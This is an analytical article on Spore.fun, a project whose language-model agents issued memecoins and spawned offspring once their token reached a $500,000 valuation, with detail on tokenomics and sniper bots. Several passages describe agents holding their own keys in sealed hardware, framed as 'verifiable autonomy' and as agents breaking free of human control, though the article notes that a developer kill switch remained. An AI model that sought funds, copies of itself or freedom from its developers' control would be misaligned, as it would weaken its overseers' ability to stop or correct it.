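# Self-spawning AI agents that reproduce when they reach a funding threshold

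## What a self-spawning agent is, and where the idea came from

A self-spawning AI agent is a program that creates and pays for other programs of its kind once its funds, or the market value of something it has issued, reach a set level. The best-documented case began in the last week of December 2024, under a project called Spore.fun. An agent issued a cryptocurrency token, traders bid up the price within days, and the agent created two offspring, Adam and Eve, each of which had to fund itself with its own token. Marvin Tong, the founder of the computing network Phala, had built Spore.fun with his team. He described it as artificial evolution, in which agents that made money would reproduce, those that didn't would delete themselves, and each generation would improve on the one before.

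Almost everything on record about the episode comes from one academic case study and the makers themselves. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) collected 17,232 posts by the founding agent between January and April 2025, traced the agents' transactions on the blockchain and interviewed two of the core developers. Tong's own account is a founding essay, *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* (marvin_tong, 2024), which circulated in translation. It is a statement of intent, and Tong had a commercial interest in the project because Phala rents out the servers that the agents had to pay for.

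The starting date is uncertain by a few days. Hu and Rong put the public launch on 25 December and the first token on the day after. But Amaral (2024), in *3 New Cryptos Launched This Week to Keep an Eye On*, wrote on the evening of 27 December that the token was four and a half days old, which points to the 23rd. The translation of Tong's essay is dated the 24th. The earlier date looks more likely. By the 27th the token had over 10,000 holders and a daily trading volume of $24 million. Six days into the experiment, 0xjs, writing for the Chinese outlet Jinse Finance, counted three agents in two generations, the founder and its two children.

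### Wallets, tokens and sealed machines

An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out with tools. A Spore.fun agent's two main tools were an account on the social network X and a cryptocurrency wallet. A wallet is essentially a secret key. A blockchain, the shared public ledger on which a cryptocurrency runs, accepts any payment signed with the right key, whether by a person or a program. A program can therefore hold and spend money without a bank account or a legal identity.

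A token is a tradeable unit that anyone can issue on an existing blockchain. The Spore.fun agents issued theirs on Solana through Pump.fun, a website that sells each new token at a price set by a bonding curve, a formula based on the amount already bought. The tokens were memecoins, which gave holders no claim on earnings. People bought them because of the attention around them and in the hope of reselling them.

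Spore.fun measured success by fully diluted valuation, which is a token's latest price multiplied by its total supply. SPORE, the founding agent's token, has a supply of one billion. CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* page lists a peak price of $0.08091 on 1 January 2025, for a valuation of about $81 million. An agent was allowed to reproduce at a valuation of $500,000, or $0.0005 per token. Neither valuation is money that the agent holds. One small purchase at a higher price raises the valuation of all one billion tokens, while a large sale would push the price down long before it was complete.

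An agent's treasury is what its wallet holds, which is different from its token's valuation. When SPORE was valued at $40 million, 0xjs put the founding agent's holdings at $4.3 million. The rules required the agent to keep a tenth of its token's supply, worth about $4 million at that valuation, so most of its holdings were very probably its own memecoin. The agent had to find buyers for those tokens before it could use them to pay rent.

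If a program owns money, whoever runs the machine can read the key and empty the wallet. To prevent this, Spore.fun ran its agents in trusted execution environments (TEEs), sealed areas of a processor that hide code and keys even from the machine's owner. The processor can also prove which code it is running, so outsiders can check that nobody has swapped the program. Phala, which supplied these machines, advertises the result as "verifiable autonomy".

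The Spore.fun agents were built with ElizaOS, an open-source framework by a developer known as Shaw. It gives a language model a lasting memory, a planning routine and connections to X and to wallets. ElizaOS agents differ from one another mainly because of a file of settings and prompts. The makers of Spore.fun treated this file as the agent's genome, which a parent would copy into its child with some random changes. The genome did not include the language model. According to Hu and Rong, all the Spore.fun agents ran on the same model, so a birth required a new file, wallet and token and a newly rented server, but not a copy of the model.

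The new program is an offspring agent because it has its own wallet and its own bills. Many agent systems also start short-lived helpers for a single task and then discard them, but these are workers, not children in the sense Spore.fun's makers meant. An agent and all its descendants form a lineage. The founder is generation 1, so Adam and Eve are in generation 2.

### When copying amounts to evolution

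Tong's essay relies throughout on natural selection, which has checkable conditions. Biologists and philosophers most often cite the version in Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduces Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations. These principles are not restricted to living things, since Lewontin's wording covers "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability". He also left the mechanism of inheritance open, so a cultural mechanism or a settings file would qualify as well as a genetic one.

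Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that the 1970 wording is awkward, because it requires reproductive success itself to be heritable. Suppose that tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones, and that height runs in families. The next generation will be taller, even if height then stops making any difference to who breeds. What has to pass down is the trait. Lewontin's later formulation corrects this. With the link between trait and breeding spelled out, as other textbook versions do, the conditions come to these:

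- **Variation:** members of the population differ in some trait.
- **Heredity:** offspring resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble unrelated members.
- **Differential reproduction:** members with different versions of the trait leave different numbers of offspring, and the trait is part of the reason.

The final clause distinguishes selection from luck. If a well-known trader happens to notice one agent but not its twin, and as a result the first leaves six children and the twin leaves none, the make-up of the population changes through drift, which is the effect of chance differences in reproduction. Drift can account for more of the change in a smaller population.

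Godfrey-Smith stresses that heredity is comparative, meaning that a child must resemble its parent more closely than it resembles its parent's rivals. If every agent starts from nearly the same file, a child resembles both about equally, and selection has almost nothing to act on. Godfrey-Smith also considers a population in which disease removes one type faster than another while nobody reproduces, and concludes that such culling is part of a process of natural selection but not enough for one. The same applies to Spore.fun's rule that unsuccessful agents self-destruct, because the survivors must also reproduce and pass on the traits that saved them.

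An agent's fitness, for most purposes, is the number of offspring it leaves. That leaves out speed, which matters for programs whose whole life cycle, in Hu and Rong's account, can run its course within hours. Godfrey-Smith gives the standard correction. Let l(x) be the chance of living to age x in days and m(x) the number of offspring at that age; a type then grows by a factor λ per day, where λ solves

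1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ · l(x) · m(x).

A type that splits in two every day has λ = 2, and one that splits every second day has λ = √2, or about 1.41. If each type starts with one individual, after ten days there are 1,024 of the fast type and 32 of the slow, even though every individual of either type left two offspring. An agent that reaches its funding threshold in an afternoon has the same kind of advantage over one that takes two weeks.

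This process could count as evolution even though human traders choose among the tokens, and even if the agents don't compete with one another for anything scarce. Godfrey-Smith argues that there is no theoretical line in biology between natural and artificial selection, and that preference and choice drive many cases of natural selection too. Lewontin denied that competition is essential, and cited Darwin's remark that a plant at the edge of a desert struggles against the drought. An agent that runs out of rent money is in much the same position, with or without rivals. It is still an open empirical question whether Spore.fun's agents differed in anything that passed from parent to child, and whether that difference affected which of them reproduced.

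### Why researchers wanted a population outside the laboratory

Some researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike processes in software, had reasons unrelated to token prices to welcome an experiment of this kind. Their classic systems, Thomas Ray's Tierra and its relative Avida, each keep a population of small self-copying programs that mutate. The programs evolved parasites, then parasites of the parasites, and some new ways to reproduce, but after that nothing fundamentally new appeared. Hu and Rong attribute this to the systems' closed design. The programs could only combine a fixed set of instructions, and their surroundings were static or repetitive, so the population eventually ran out of new strategies to find. Open-ended evolution, meaning an endless supply of new forms, remains perhaps the field's largest unsolved problem.

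The proposed remedy is an open system, one that keeps exchanging energy or information with its surroundings. The better argument for it is that evolution on Earth has often produced new forms in response to changes from outside, and neither Tierra nor Avida had a comparable source of outside change. Another argument is that life on Earth maintains its order by taking in sunlight and giving off heat, whereas disorder in an isolated system can only grow or stay level. This explains little about Tierra, since a computer running it also draws power and gives off heat.

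Hu and Rong hypothesize that a live token market supplies both a substitute for energy, in the form of traders' money, and an environment that keeps changing, because traders behave unpredictably. A changing environment gives evolution something to respond to, but the organisms must also be able to vary enough to respond. The mutations planned for Spore.fun were adjustments to things like how often an agent posts or how its prompts are phrased. Whether these allow more variation than Tierra's instruction set depends mostly on how much a language model's behaviour changes when its prompt does.

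### Plantoid, the LIFE contract and Truth Terminal

The idea of something that collects cryptocurrency and spends it on offspring was already nine years old when Tong called Spore.fun the first experiment in autonomous AI reproduction. Tong may be right if the claim is limited to agents built on language models.

Plantoid, a project by the artist Primavera De Filippi, dates from 2015. The first one was a plant-like sculpture with a bitcoin wallet, made from scrap found in an abandoned train yard. CoinDesk's *This Robot Plant Needs You and Bitcoin to Reproduce* described how people send it money and its leaves unfurl one by one as the balance grows. At a threshold that differs between sculptures, the Plantoid signals with colour and light that it is ready to reproduce. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, then commission designers, artists and coders to build its offspring.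 The artists receive a share of their Plantoid's tips and of the money from all its descendants, so they profit from building one that people like.

The plan meets the three conditions in theory, with human builders supplying the variation and donors doing the selecting. Early on, the first Plantoid had taken in only 0.0105 bitcoin, then worth $3.38. The series did continue, and Gazelli Art House's *Plantoid14* page dates that sculpture to 2023, but its number doesn't prove that donations to one sculpture paid for another.

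The LIFE project, by the Tokyo artificial-life company Alternative Machine, removed human builders from the process. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024; written in 2022) describes agents that are smart contracts on Ethereum and hold its currency, Ether. Each agent uses a modified version of Richard Dawkins's Biomorph program to compute a branching figure from its stored genome. It sells certificates of ownership of that picture, called non-fungible tokens (NFTs). Once it has saved a certain amount of Ether, it copies itself with a mutation that changes the child's look and behaviour. An agent whose pictures sell for more can leave more offspring.

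Two engineering details recur in later systems. First, Masumori and colleagues found that the cheapest way to reproduce was to give each child a minimal contract that held its own genome and borrowed all its working functions from one shared contract. The Spore.fun agents would similarly carry separate settings files and share a language model. Second, a contract on Ethereum cannot start anything by itself, so the agents depended on outsiders to call them at every step. They offered a bounty to anyone who triggered the function, paying back more Ether than the call cost. The contract's own code still determined what happened next, including whether it could afford a child.

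The population reached 225 agents on Rinkeby, a network for testing Ethereum programs. Test-network Ether has no market value, so the run showed that the copying worked but little about what paying customers would select. A launch on the main network was still a plan when Masumori and colleagues wrote their paper.

Neither project attracted much money. Truth Terminal did in 2024, although it did not reproduce. It was a chatbot persona run on X by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey, and it posted obscene and absurd jokes and talked of wanting "to escape into the wild". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. Hu and Rong call the payment an investment that the bot secured independently, while DL News called it a donation to Ayrey for independent research. Ayrey says Andreessen first checked with him privately that the bot was truly autonomous. Its autonomy was limited, however,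 because Ayrey approved the posts before they went out, as Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* noted.

The larger sums came from a memecoin, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), and accounts differ on who issued it. Contemporary evidence points to someone other than Truth Terminal, although Hu and Rong write that the bot issued the coin itself. The BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) reports that on 10 October 2024 an anonymous account with few followers replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to the new coin. Three days later Ayrey wrote on X, in a post that ForkLog reproduced, that someone else had made the coin and tagged the bot, "which then endorsed it". DL News reported the same. The confusion probably comes from the coin's description on Pump.fun, whose writer had good reason to make the bot's connection to it look close. Unchained found that the description called the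 coin the first meme created by Truth Terminal.

Truth Terminal still profited from the coin. On 12 October its wallet received more than 1.9 million GOAT, worth about $526,000 when Unchained reported on it, and Hu and Rong give the coin's peak valuation as $1 billion. A second joke coin, Fartcoin, passed $1 billion in the week before Spore.fun began. Fortune (2024) reported that, as with GOAT, a chatbot had thought up the idea and an unidentified person had launched it on Pump.fun. The two coins were good evidence that a chatbot's jokes could attract a great deal of speculative money, but because a person had issued each one, they were not evidence that a program could issue a token and manage the proceeds unaided.

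Spore.fun's design left that step to the agent and made reproduction depend on the token's price. Plantoid and the LIFE contract had earlier made it depend on the wallet's balance, and two systems from 2026 did so again.

| System | Date | What triggers reproduction | Real money? | Recorded births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plantoid | 2015 onwards | Donations reach a threshold that varies by sculpture | Yes; $3.38 for the first at its debut | Later sculptures exist, but neither CoinDesk nor Gazelli Art House traces one to an earlier one's funds |
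| LIFE contract | 2022 | Ether from picture sales reaches a set amount | No; test network | Yes; a population of 225 agents, according to Masumori and colleagues |
| Truth Terminal | 2024 | None | Yes | None |
| Spore.fun | December 2024 onwards | The token's fully diluted valuation reaches $500,000 | Yes | Yes; 13 offspring in generations 2 to 5, according to Hu and Rong, who cite a family tree on a public wiki |

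## How Spore.fun agents qualified to reproduce

Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network wrote the rules under which a Spore.fun agent could reproduce, and Phala also charged the agents for their servers. Traders bought an agent's token, and the agent raised money for its server from its own holding of that token. Phala calls this a "closed-loop economy" on a customer page, which is misleading because the design gave the agents no income except money from new buyers.

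In the essay, Tong warns readers that the game "is not designed to make you rich" and that they shouldn't invest lightly, but an agent could pay its rent only if people invested.

### The Ten Commandments

Tong called his rules the Ten Commandments of Spore, and 0xjs lists all ten. Only an AI may create an AI, and each one has to earn its own wealth. Agents earn the right to reproduce if they succeed and must self-destruct if they fail. Offspring inherit traits from their parents, with random mutations to keep them diverse. Under the remaining rules, agents must compete, adapt, act transparently and leave a legacy for the next generation.

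On paper, the commandments cover the three conditions for natural selection. Mutation supplies variation, inheritance supplies heredity, and the rules on success and failure supply differential reproduction. But the commandments are too vague for a program to follow. None contains a number, a deadline or a definition of success, so the system's behaviour depended on settings that the makers chose separately. The founding agent was an exception to the first commandment, because people built it.

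### From launch to the $500,000 line

An agent began as an ElizaOS program inside a trusted execution environment, where it generated its own wallet keys. ChainCatcher's *The application of TEE in AI agents* (2024), a commentary from the week of the launch, explains that this attracted attention because, with most agents at the time, a person opened the wallet and still had the key after handing it over to the program.

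Hu and Rong report that Spore's developers kept a kill switch and could terminate any agent at will. They could therefore stop an agent from spending its money, even though nobody outside the sealed machine could spend it. The commentary's conclusion that agents like Spore's had broken free of human control over their assets may be right about the wallet, but it doesn't extend to the agent itself.

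The agent then issued its token on Pump.fun and bought a share of the supply for itself. It also created its own X login inside the sealed area and began to post memes, price announcements and replies. Of the founder's posts that Hu and Rong collected, 946 were original and 16,268 were replies to other accounts, or about 17 for every original post. The founder therefore attracted buyers mostly by joining existing conversations.

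From then on the agent had to pay for its computing. Hu and Rong write that rental fees came directly from the token treasury and that self-funding worked as the developers designed it. But the only figures they give are counts of births and one wallet balance, which don't show how much rent the agents paid or in what currency. The evidence that the agents covered their own bills is therefore weaker than the evidence that they reproduced.

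An agent needed a $500,000 valuation to reproduce. According to Tong's essay, its token also had to enter a pool on Raydium, an exchange on Solana. A Raydium pool is a reserve of a token and another currency, which anyone can swap for each other at an automatically calculated price. Hu and Rong treat the Raydium listing as something an agent earned by reaching $500,000, not as a requirement for reproducing. All the sources give the same $500,000 figure, but three of them amount to one source. The account by 0xjs and Phala Network's *Real Code for Real dAGI* (2025) both follow Tong's essay closely, in places almost word for word. Hu and Rong provide some independent evidence, because they also examined transactions on the blockchain.

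When the valuation crossed the threshold, a routine named spawnOffspring() created a wallet for the child, launched a new token on Pump.fun and copied the parent's settings file. Hu and Rong report that the routine worked every time. Problems began moments later, when trading bots bought up the children's tokens. An agent that failed to qualify was supposed to shut itself down.

### How the tokens were divided

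0xjs sets out how each agent's token was divided. The founding agent bought 10.1% of its own token's supply at launch. It kept 10% and gave 0.1% to the ai16z DAO, an investment group whose members vote using its token. Shaw, the developer of ElizaOS, founded the DAO, so the gift amounted to a small royalty for the software. Traders could buy the other 89.9%.

A child took a larger share of its own token, 15.1%, of which it kept 10%, gave 5% to its parent, and gave 0.1% to the ai16z DAO. To pay for the birth, the parent sold enough of its own tokens to raise 10 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency), worth roughly $2,000 in late December 2024.

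The parent's 5% stake in each child made reproduction look like an excellent investment. If a child reached the funding threshold, that stake had a nominal value of $25,000, more than ten times what the parent had raised for the birth. The benefit extended only one generation, however: the founder received 5% of Adam's and Eve's tokens but no share of their children's, whereas the artists who built a Plantoid were to receive money from all its descendants. The $25,000 was also, again, only a valuation, based on a token that might be a few days old.

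### Why a valuation is not a budget

An agent that qualified at exactly $500,000 and had kept its full tenth of the tokens held $50,000 worth at the latest price. Selling them would have brought in less, by an amount that can be calculated from the automated pool's pricing formula.

In the standard kind of pool, the amount of money multiplied by the number of tokens stays constant through every trade, apart from fees. Let S be the dollar value of the SOL in the pool and T the number of tokens in it. The price of a token is then S/T. If somebody sells q tokens into the pool, the constant product means that the seller receives

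S · q / (T + q)

and that the new price is the old one multiplied by (T / (T + q))².

Suppose a pool contains $50,000 worth of SOL and 100 million tokens, out of a total supply of one billion. The price is $0.0005, the valuation is $500,000, and the agent qualifies. The agent holds a tenth of the supply, also 100 million tokens. If it sells them all, it receives $25,000, half of their nominal value. The price falls by three-quarters and the valuation drops to $125,000. These proceeds depend heavily on the assumed size of the pool. At the same starting price, a pool with $20,000 worth of SOL and 40 million tokens would pay the agent only about $14,300.

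In the larger pool, an agent that had only just qualified would have to sell about 4.2 million tokens to raise $2,000 for its first child. The sale would lower its valuation to roughly $461,000, which is back below the threshold.

Buying moves the price just as easily. In the same pool, a purchase of about $14,600 would lift the valuation from $250,000 to $500,000. If nobody else sold in between, the buyer could sell immediately afterwards and lose little more than the fees. As Hu and Rong describe the rule, crossing the threshold was enough to trigger a birth. Triggering one this way would have cost much more if the price had to hold for a day or the agent had to have a minimum amount in SOL. A birth is therefore good evidence that somebody bought the parent's token at a certain price, but not that the parent could support itself.

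A token's price is even more fragile if a few people own most of the supply. ChainCatcher's *Analysis of Concentration of Holdings in Six Major AI Tokens* (2025) reports work by Bubblemaps, which groups wallets that appear to be connected. Bubblemaps put SPORE's concentration at over 50% in early January, compared with 38% for ai16z's token and 20% for AIXBT. Even if the SPORE figure includes the founding agent's own 10%, connected groups of other holders would have owned more than 40% of the supply. Any one of these groups could have cut the value of the agent's treasury by selling.

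The right to reproduce depended on the valuation, but survival depended on runway, the number of days of computing that the agent could pay for. Selling tokens to pay for computing extends an agent's runway but lowers its valuation. An agent that keeps all its tokens can have a high valuation and still be unable to pay for computing. The two systems of 2026 avoid this problem by making reproduction depend on a cash balance.

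### What the founder's wallet probably held

There are two published figures for the founding agent's treasury. 0xjs reported $4.3 million in the first week, and Hu and Rong give a wallet balance of $114,072.45 on 18 May 2025, when the token's market capitalisation was $1.1 million. Hu and Rong use market capitalisation interchangeably with the fully diluted figure, although market capitalisation counts only the tokens in circulation.

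| Date | Valuation of SPORE | Founder's holdings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About six days after launch | $40 million | $4.3 million | 10.8% |
| 18 May 2025 | $1.1 million | $114,072 | 10.4% |

Both shares are close to the 10% that the agent was supposed to keep under the rules, so the treasury probably still consisted mostly of SPORE in May. Hu and Rong do not report this; it is an inference from the totals.

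The token's valuation and the wallet's value both fell by about 97% between the two dates, which is stronger evidence than either share alone. Money held in dollars would not have shrunk with the token. If the agent had converted $200,000 of its holdings into dollars in January and kept them, its wallet would have contained more than $114,072 in May even if SPORE had become worthless.

The May figures also allow a rough estimate of how much else was in the wallet. If the agent still had its full tenth of the SPORE, that share was worth about $110,000, which leaves about $4,000. Since $1.1 million is a rounded figure, the remainder could be anything from nothing to about $9,000. Some of that may have been tokens from Adam and Eve, which the agent couldn't spend on rent. If the agent had sold some of its SPORE and kept the proceeds, the cash share would be larger, and the wallet's total would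 be close to 10% of $1.1 million by coincidence.

Solana's ledger is public, so someone could settle the matter by listing what the wallet held on 18 May. Hu and Rong cite a page on Dune, a site that compiles blockchain data, but give only the total. Until somebody publishes the breakdown, $114,072 is best treated as an upper limit on the founder's budget, which was probably much smaller.

Tong described a later plan that addressed the problem by having Eve's descendants set aside fixed portions of the treasury for operating capital, trading liquidity and the parent's share of profits. Adam's branch was to continue without such protections.

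### Where the accounts of the rules differ

Only 0xjs reports the split of 10% for the agent and 5% for its parent, and accounts of some other rules conflict. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) described Spore.fun on 3 January from publicly available information. Hu and Rong wrote months later and had interviewed the developers, so some of the differences may reflect changes the developers made after launch.

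| Rule | Chaffer and colleagues | Hu and Rong | Tong's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children per qualifying parent | Two | One or more | No number |
| What shapes a child | Votes by the parent's token holders | Random mutation, with some influence from votes | Inheritance and random mutation |
| Cause of death | Valuation falls below a set level | Valuation fails to reach $500,000 in time, for example within 14 days | The agent fails to create value |
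| Leftover funds | Go to the parent | Go to a communal treasury | Return to the system |

Each parent was probably limited to two children at first. The founder had two, Adam and Eve, and 0xjs counted four agents being prepared for the next generation, which makes two each. But Hu and Rong record six births in that generation, so Adam or Eve had at least three. Either the makers relaxed the limit or the software never enforced it. Chaffer and colleagues describe $500,000 as the "current" threshold, which implies that the makers could change the threshold too.

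The conflict over death is more serious, because the two versions select for different things. A deadline tests each agent once, early in its life, so an agent that reached $500,000 on its second day would be safe from then on, however low its token fell. A minimum valuation tests every agent continuously, including those that have already reproduced. Under that rule, an agent that sells tokens to pay its rent also pushes its valuation towards the level at which it must die.

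Missing a deadline cannot have been the only cause of death. According to Hu and Rong, the founder was the only surviving agent by May 2025. Adam and Eve were both gone, although at least one of them had produced children and must therefore have passed the $500,000 test. That agent must have died for another reason, such as falling below a minimum valuation, an unpaid server bill or a decision by the developers. The two versions of the rule are compatible if the deadline applied to young agents and the minimum to older ones, but neither Hu and Rong nor Chaffer and colleagues describe this combination.

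How much a parent risks by having children depends partly on who gets a dead child's leftover funds. If they return to the parent instead of going to a communal treasury, each failure costs the lineage less, so it makes sense to have many children and expect most of them to fail. In practice the sums were probably small under either rule, because an agent that died for lack of buyers would have held mainly a token that nobody wanted.

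The launch date is uncertain by about three days, but whichever proposed date is correct, the founder qualified and had both its children within about six days of launch, well inside a 14-day limit.

The accounts differ most on human involvement. Tong's essay promises agents "completely free from human intervention", while Chaffer and colleagues describe token holders voting on a child agent's traits and purpose. The makers' later statements support Chaffer and colleagues. In a post about a voting system due to start in March 2025, Phala writes that Spore.fun's agents evolve through "community-driven governance", in which people stake tokens, or lock them up, to vote. Phala proposed encrypting the votes until the count was complete, because speculators might otherwise stake large amounts just before a deadline, swing the result and withdraw their tokens at once. By then, at the latest, token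 holders had a formal say in the agents' evolution and could also influence which agents qualified to reproduce by buying their tokens.

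## How child tokens were launched, and how snipers captured them

Spore.fun births were easy to predict. Anyone could watch a parent's valuation approach $500,000, and the token sale that paid for the birth and the child's new wallet were both visible on Solana's ledger. Snipers are traders, usually bots, that buy a new token in the first moments of its launch to resell it. Hu and Rong report that snipers monitored the parents' wallets for signs of a launch.

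### What the first buyer gets

Pump.fun's bonding curve uses the same constant-product rule as a Raydium pool, except that it starts with SOL that nobody has paid in. Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*, give the starting values for September 2025: 30 of these virtual SOL and 1.073 billion tokens, of which 793.1 million are actually for sale. If the formula contains x SOL and y tokens, every trade keeps

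x · y = 30 × 1,073,000,000

and the price of a token is x / y. A buyer who spends s SOL receives

y · s / (x + s)

tokens, before fees. Gafarov (2026), in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, tested the constant-product rule on trades from September 2026 and reproduced 99.6% of the purchases. The example below assumes that Pump.fun already used the same starting values in late December 2024, when Adam and Eve launched their tokens.

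A sniper that spends 10 SOL, then about $2,000, before anyone else buys receives 268 million tokens, or 26.8% of the supply of one billion. Later buyers who want the same number of tokens have to pay 20 SOL. If the sniper then sells, it receives 20 SOL, double what it spent.

| Step | SOL in the formula | Tokens in the formula | Price compared with launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 30 | 1,073 million | 1.00 |
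| Sniper buys 268 million tokens for 10 SOL | 40 | 805 million | 1.78 |
| Later buyers pay 20 SOL for another 268 million | 60 | 537 million | 4.00 |
| Sniper sells everything for 20 SOL | 40 | 805 million | 1.78 |

The sale cuts the price by 56%. The later buyers could now get only 10 SOL for the tokens that cost them 20, so they have lost the 10 SOL that the sniper gained. The curve holds no real money at the start, so any profit an early buyer takes out is money that other traders put in. Pump.fun's fee, 1.25% per trade in 2025, would cost the sniper about 0.4 SOL.

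The sniper also risks little. If nobody else trades, it can sell its tokens back to the curve and lose only about 2.5% in fees.

A Spore.fun child was supposed to buy 15.1% of its own token's supply. Buying that share before anyone else would have cost about 4.9 SOL, but a sniper who spent 10 SOL next would still have received 20.5% of the supply, more than the child. If the sniper had bought first, the child's share would have cost 9.2 SOL, nearly all of the 10 SOL its parent had raised for the birth.

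Hu and Rong write that snipers bought "the initial bonding-curve supply", but they probably mean the cheap early part of it. Buying all 793.1 million tokens on the curve takes 85 SOL. The token then "graduates", which means Pump.fun closes the curve and puts the money into an ordinary pool with the remaining 206.9 million tokens. At $200 per SOL, the token would then be valued at about $82,000. A child would therefore have entered its Raydium pool at roughly a sixth of the $500,000 valuation it needed to reproduce, which suggests that the Raydium listing was neither an extra requirement nor a reward for reaching that valuation.

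By the same calculation, another 125 SOL of net purchases in the new pool would raise the valuation to $500,000. A child token needed only about 210 SOL ($42,000) of net buying after launch to gain the right to reproduce. Snipers' purchases counted towards that total until they sold.

### Who can buy in the same block

According to Hu and Rong, snipers bought the children's tokens in the same block as the launch. A Solana block lasts only about 0.4 seconds, so knowing that a birth was close would have helped a bot prepare but isn't enough to explain such speed.

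Hu and Rong cite earlier work on snipers, *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots* (2022), which covers Ethereum and the BNB Smart Chain. Bots on those chains can read the mempool, a queue of transactions waiting to enter a block. Solana has no public mempool, so Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading*, treat a purchase by another wallet in the creation block as a sign that the token's creator controls that wallet too. They expect outside snipers to arrive one to five blocks later. Pine Analytics' *Exit Liquidity Machines* likewise concludes that buying in the creation block typically requires transactions signed in advance, private coordination, or infrastructure shared with the creator.

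Outsiders on other blockchains can sometimes buy a token in the same block that launches it. DL News described snipers on Base, a network linked to Ethereum, who did this by sending their transactions through private channels. One paid more than $44,000 in fees on a $190,000 purchase.

The Spore.fun snipers may have had similarly privileged access, or somebody may have known the launch details beforehand. Hu and Rong may also be using "same block" loosely to mean the first few seconds. They don't identify the wallets or blocks involved, and nothing in their account points to an insider.

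### How common sniping is

Spore.fun's trouble with early buyers was common on Pump.fun. The available counts cover different sets of tokens and define early buying differently, so they can't be combined into a single rate.

| Source | Tokens examined | What was counted | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine Analytics | Pump.fun launches over about a month in spring 2025 | Sniping in the creation block | Over 50% |
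| Pine Analytics | The same launches | Sniping in the creation block by a wallet that had directly exchanged SOL with the creator | About 1.75% |
| Luo and colleagues | 6,000 Pump.fun tokens | Purchase in the creation block by a wallet other than the creator's | About 25% |
| Gafarov | Pump.fun launches over 88 hours in September 2026 | Early buying by one team of 126 wallets | About 5% |

Coordinated buying is also common among tokens that did well. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) examined 707 high-return memecoins and found bundle buys in 133 of them. In a bundle buy, several wallets buy together to disguise concentrated ownership. The bundles took 15.7% of the supply on average.

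Pine Analytics' 1.75% figure counts only wallets with a direct payment link to the creator, so the true share of insider sniping is at least that high. These wallets made over 15,000 SOL in a month from about 15,000 launches, or roughly one SOL per launch. They profited from 87% of their snipes and sold all their tokens within a minute in more than half of them.

The children may have made their tokens more attractive to snipers by buying some themselves. Gafarov found that snipers were much more likely to buy a token if its creator had made a large initial purchase. A token whose child creator spent about 5 SOL on it would therefore have been a more likely target, assuming bots behaved similarly in early 2025.

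### Whether snipers destroyed the children's tokens

Hu and Rong write that snipers "wiped out" a generation. Snipers plausibly took supply and made later buyers pay more, but it's much less clear that they caused the tokens to fail.

Most Pump.fun tokens fail. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (Mancino, 2025) found that fewer than 2% reached a major decentralised exchange in the last quarter of 2024, when Spore.fun began. Spore.fun's child tokens had far more publicity than a typical token and should have done better, but a failed launch alone still isn't evidence of sniping.

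Larger samples don't show that sniped tokens do much worse. Luo and colleagues compared tokens with and without early-buying bots, and found that their peak returns and times to collapse largely overlapped. They concluded that the bots mainly shift profits from slower traders to faster ones. Gafarov matched tokens bought by the 126-wallet team with similar tokens that no large team had bought. Of the team's tokens, 53% accumulated 20 SOL in their curves, compared with 21% of the others, but only 7.9% graduated, compared with 7.3%. These comparisons can't rule out that the team picked tokens that were already going to rise.

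In tokens that attracted known groups of early buyers, Gafarov found that people who bought after the first minute together put in an average of 2.34 SOL more per token than they took out. The group members came out only 0.21 SOL ahead, so most of the money went to other early buyers, creators and fees. Counting the tokens that some late buyers still held, valued at what each holder could have sold them for, reduced the shortfall only to 2.16 SOL.

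Snipers therefore most likely harmed a Spore.fun child indirectly. When they sold, the losses fell on the people the child depended on to keep buying its token and replying to its posts.

### The three launch schemes

The developers changed the launch procedure twice. Hu and Rong label the three versions Generation 1, 2 and 3, but these can't be the generations of the family tree, because the founder survived and generation 2 had children. "First, second and third launch schemes" are clearer names. Hu and Rong give the only detailed account of the schemes, and they don't say which births used which scheme.

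**The first scheme** had no protection. The parent launched a single token, and snipers bought the early supply before ordinary traders could.

**The second scheme** spread the parent's funds across seven candidate tokens, and the agent kept the one snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers complained that this was a "pre-announced rug", referring to a rug pull, in which a token's makers take buyers' money and abandon the token. The complaint was reasonable, since six of the seven tokens were certain to be abandoned and buyers couldn't know which one would survive.

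The bonding curve also made this a weak defence. A sniper could buy all seven tokens and sell the six rejected ones back, losing little more than the fees if it sold before other holders. Slower sellers would have taken the losses. The defence also reduced the parent's stake. If the parent had divided 10 SOL equally among the seven, it would have held 4.9% of the surviving token's supply, compared with 26.8% if it had put the whole sum into one launch.

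In **the third scheme**, the agent created candidate tokens one after another, watched the early purchases, and dropped any token whose buying pattern exceeded a suspicion threshold. It published a token's address only once the pattern looked organic. Until then, ordinary followers had no official way to know which token was the real child, so they were less likely to put money into one that the agent later dropped.

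The third scheme was fairer to followers, but bots could still buy as soon as the agent published the address. Operators could also disguise earlier purchases by spreading them over many wallets and blocks to resemble independent demand, a tactic Luo and colleagues describe. Hu and Rong don't report how much of the supply snipers took under any of the schemes, so we can't tell how well the third one worked.

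McMenamin, Mratinic and Dominguez, of the engineering firm Nethermind, studied the same problem at Virtuals, another platform for AI-agent tokens. They argue that snipers need to act faster than everyone else and to be able to resell within minutes. Spore.fun's schemes tried to reduce the advantage of speed but did nothing about quick resale. One of the Nethermind proposals would have buyers commit to not selling before a time they choose, and would first fill the orders of those who commit to waiting longest.

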